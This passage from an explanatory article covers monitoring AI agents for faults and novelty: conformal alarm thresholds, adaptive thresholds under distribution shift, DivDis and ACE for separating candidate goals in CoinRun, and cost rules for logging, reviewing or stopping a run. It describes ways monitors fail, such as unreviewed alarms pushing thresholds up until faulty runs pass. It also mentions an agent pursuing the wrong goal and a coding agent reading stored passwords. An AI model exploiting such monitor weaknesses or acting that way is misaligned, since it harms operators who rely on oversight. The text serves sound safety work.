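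To get the promised 95% detection rate, an operator would instead have to set $\delta$ = 0.05. Each network's error would then exceed the threshold on about 95% of normal steps, and on at least 95% of anomalous steps if their errors are at least as high as normal ones. Prashant and colleagues acknowledge that a high guaranteed detection rate brings many false alarms, so they require all five networks to agree before raising an alarm. This also weakens detection, because if the networks' errors were independent, a fault that barely changed them would trigger an alarm with probability 0.95⁵, or about 77%.

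Prashant and colleagues' detector had an average AUROC between 0.73 and 0.81 in four simulated environments with altered physics or disturbed actions, better than PEDM and DEXTER in each. They also count rarely visited states as out of distribution, even if the environment is unchanged, and the detector had an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.94 on these. In generated worlds, an agent that is working properly keeps reaching such states, so detecting them would cause false alarms.

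### When the kind of level changes

The 1% bound lapses at the first flooded maze, which doesn't come from the same source as the 99 dry ones.

If only the mix of levels changes, the operator can reweight the calibration data. For example, if long mazes become twice as common, each long maze in the calibration set should count for more. Reweighting requires the operator to know the change in frequencies or estimate it very accurately, and the relation between inputs and outcomes must stay the same (Gibbs and Candès, 2021, *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*). It can't help with the first flooded maze, because the calibration set contains no flooded mazes to weight.

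Gibbs and Candès propose adjusting the detector after each outcome instead. In the version that Gui, Barber and Ma (2026) analyse in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, the threshold $h$ changes by

$$h_{t+1} = h_t + \eta\,(e_t - \alpha)$$

In monitoring, $\alpha$ would be the target false alarm rate, and $e_t$ would be 1 if run $t$ raised a false alarm and 0 otherwise. With a step size $\eta$ of 0.1 and a target of 1%, a false alarm raises the threshold by 0.099 and a run without one lowers it by 0.001. In the earlier example, harmless new levels increased the false alarm rate from 1% to 20%. This rule would need roughly 180 runs, with about a dozen false alarms, to bring the rate down to 3%.

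The long-run guarantee holds without any assumption about the levels. If scores lie between 0 and $B$ and the threshold starts in that range, the average false alarm rate over $T$ runs differs from the target by at most $(B+\eta)/(\eta T)$. With $B$ = 10 and the settings above, this bound is about 10 percentage points after 1,000 runs and falls to one percentage point after 10,100 runs.

If one maze in a hundred is flooded, a detector that raises a false alarm in every flooded maze and nowhere else still meets the 1% false-alarm target.

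The original version of the rule adjusts the percentile at which the threshold sits, and after too many false alarms it switches the detector off by accepting every score. Gibbs and Candès used a step size of 0.005 with a target of 10%. With the same step size and a target of 1%, three false alarms at the start would disable the detector for about 97 runs.

Somebody also has to check which alarms were false. Suppose nobody checks, the rule treats every alarm as false, and a faulty update raises the mean score to 3.97 in all runs. The threshold then climbs from 2.33 to about 6.30, where the detector flags only 1% of the faulty runs. The threshold doesn't climb this way if a person reviews each alarm and only false alarms raise it. Runs without an alarm need no review, because a missed fault lowers the threshold only slightly.

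With a constant step size, the threshold keeps fluctuating even after the levels have stopped changing. Shrinking the steps over time lets it settle but makes it slow to react to the next change. Gui and colleagues work out how closely an operator can require the number of false alarms to match its target before the requirement becomes harmful. Even a perfectly set threshold produces a varying number of false alarms. Over 10,000 independent runs at a rate of 1%, it would produce 100 on average, with a standard deviation of about 10. If the operator tolerates deviations of about this size, an algorithm can use an ordinary conformal threshold and override it only when the count strays too far. A stricter requirement forces the algorithm to depart repeatedly from the right threshold, even if the levels never change.

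*Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) presents a method that adapts to shifts of varying size, and *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) aims to adapt sooner. Both methods learn from the outcomes of earlier predictions, so review is still needed.

### Novelty that bears on the goal

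A detector could compare several goals that fit the training data and raise an alarm only when they call for different behaviour. It could then ignore the jukebox in the Minecraft world, which was new but made no difference to the agent's task, and still flag a misplaced coin, which separates two goals that were equivalent in training.

An ordinary ensemble is unlikely to contain such alternatives, because its members tend to learn the same simple rule. DivDis, which Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) introduce in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, trains for them deliberately. One network has several output layers, called heads. Every head must give the right answers on labelled training data. On unlabelled data from the new setting, training makes the heads' predictions $\hat y_i$ and $\hat y_j$ as independent as possible by minimising their mutual information:

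$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\hat y_i, \hat y_j) \,\|\, p(\hat y_i)\,p(\hat y_j)\big)$$

The heads should be trained to give independent answers on the new data rather than simply to disagree, since a head could disagree by copying another head's rule and reversing its answers. Mutual information measures this dependence. For two equally common answers, it is ln 2 whether the heads always agree or always disagree, and 0 if they are independent. A few labels from the new setting, preferably for cases where the heads differ most, then show which head is right.

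One test of DivDis used pictures of land birds and water birds. In the training data, every water bird appeared against water and every land bird against land, so a network could ignore the bird and classify the background. DivDis reached 82.4% accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background, compared with 34.8% for an ordinary ensemble of two networks. Using labels to choose the better of those two networks gave only 36.0%, so DivDis's gain came mainly from training its heads to differ.

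*CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) applies a similar idea to the agent that runs past misplaced coins. Its method, ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation), first trains on levels with the coin at the right end. It then collects images, without any rewards, from the first 50 steps of 50 levels with randomly placed coins. ACE compares these images with the rewarded and unrewarded situations from training and produces two candidate rewards, one for reaching the right end and one for reaching the coin. A "prudent" agent pursues the average of both. Alternatively, a person looks at one typical image for each candidate and picks the correct reward, and the agent trains briefly on it.

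Armstrong and colleagues tested the agents on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins:

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Moves right with random jumps | 55.50% |
| Standard trained agent | 59.13% |
| Prudent ACE agent | 65.42% |
| ACE agent after one human choice | 71.70% |

The paper describes the last result as more than a fourfold improvement because ACE beat the random right-mover by 16.20 percentage points, while the standard agent beat it by 3.63. The improvement is smaller when measured by missed coins, which fell from about 41% of levels to 28%. The paper gives no score for an agent trained on the true reward in such levels, so it is unclear how many of the remaining misses come from the wrong goal rather than from monsters and lava. ACE is also proprietary, which makes it hard to check how it found the two candidates.

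Neither DivDis nor ACE is an alarm system, and neither paper measures false alarms. Lee and colleagues tested DivDis only on classifiers. A monitor could still use the candidate goals. It would not raise an alarm about a new background if both goals led to the same route, but it would if one led to the coin and the other to the right-hand wall.

Such a monitor can only compare the goals it has. If the coin is at the right end of every unlabelled level, training on those levels won't teach the candidates to separate the coin from the right end. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) found that the results of DivDis and a similar method depend strongly on how often the misleading cue still matches the right answer in the unlabelled data, and that neither method is best in every case. In an open-ended world, the operator would have to collect new levels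 and retrain repeatedly. A filter for relevance to the goal would also miss harm unrelated to the goal, such as a coding agent reading stored passwords while fixing the right bug.

### Deciding what an alarm should trigger

Some false alarms will remain, but not every alarm has to stop the agent. The detector can log the run for later, ask a person to look, or stop the agent at once. Let $p$ be the probability that the agent is faulty, $L$ the loss if a faulty agent carries on, and $C$ the cost of stopping. If stopping prevents the whole loss, it is better than only logging when

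$$pL > C$$

Asking for help costs $A$ for the reviewer's time. If the agent is faulty, a share $d$ of the loss occurs before the reviewer stops it, so the expected cost is $A + p(dL + C)$. Suppose that stopping costs 10, a review costs 1, an unstopped fault costs 1,000, and a tenth of that loss occurs during the review. With the fault rates and alarm rates from the earlier base-rate example, the expected costs are:

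| Situation | Chance of a fault | Log | Ask | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any run, before the detector's result | 0.1% | 1.0 | 1.1 | 10 |
| Alarm in new levels, 20% false alarm rate | 0.47% | 4.7 | 1.5 | 10 |
| Alarm in familiar levels, 1% false alarm rate | 8.7% | 87 | 10.6 | 10 |

The same alarm therefore justifies stopping the agent in a familiar level but only requesting help in a new one. If reviewers have time to handle the extra false alarms, the operator can avoid most of the harm from them without changing the threshold.

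The conformal p-value can't replace $p$ in this calculation, because it takes no account of how common faults are.

Asking for help prevents no loss if the damage is complete before anyone can respond, as when an agent has already sent a confidential file. In that case $d$ is 1, and a review only adds work. To prevent the loss, the detector would have to hold the action until somebody approves it. Stopping can also be dangerous, since a car that brakes suddenly on a motorway may cause a worse accident than the fault would have.

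Stopping a run early also makes it harder to learn whether the alarm was false, because nobody sees how the run would have ended. An adaptive threshold depends on that information, so an operator who stops the agent at every alarm may have little reliable feedback for adjusting the threshold.
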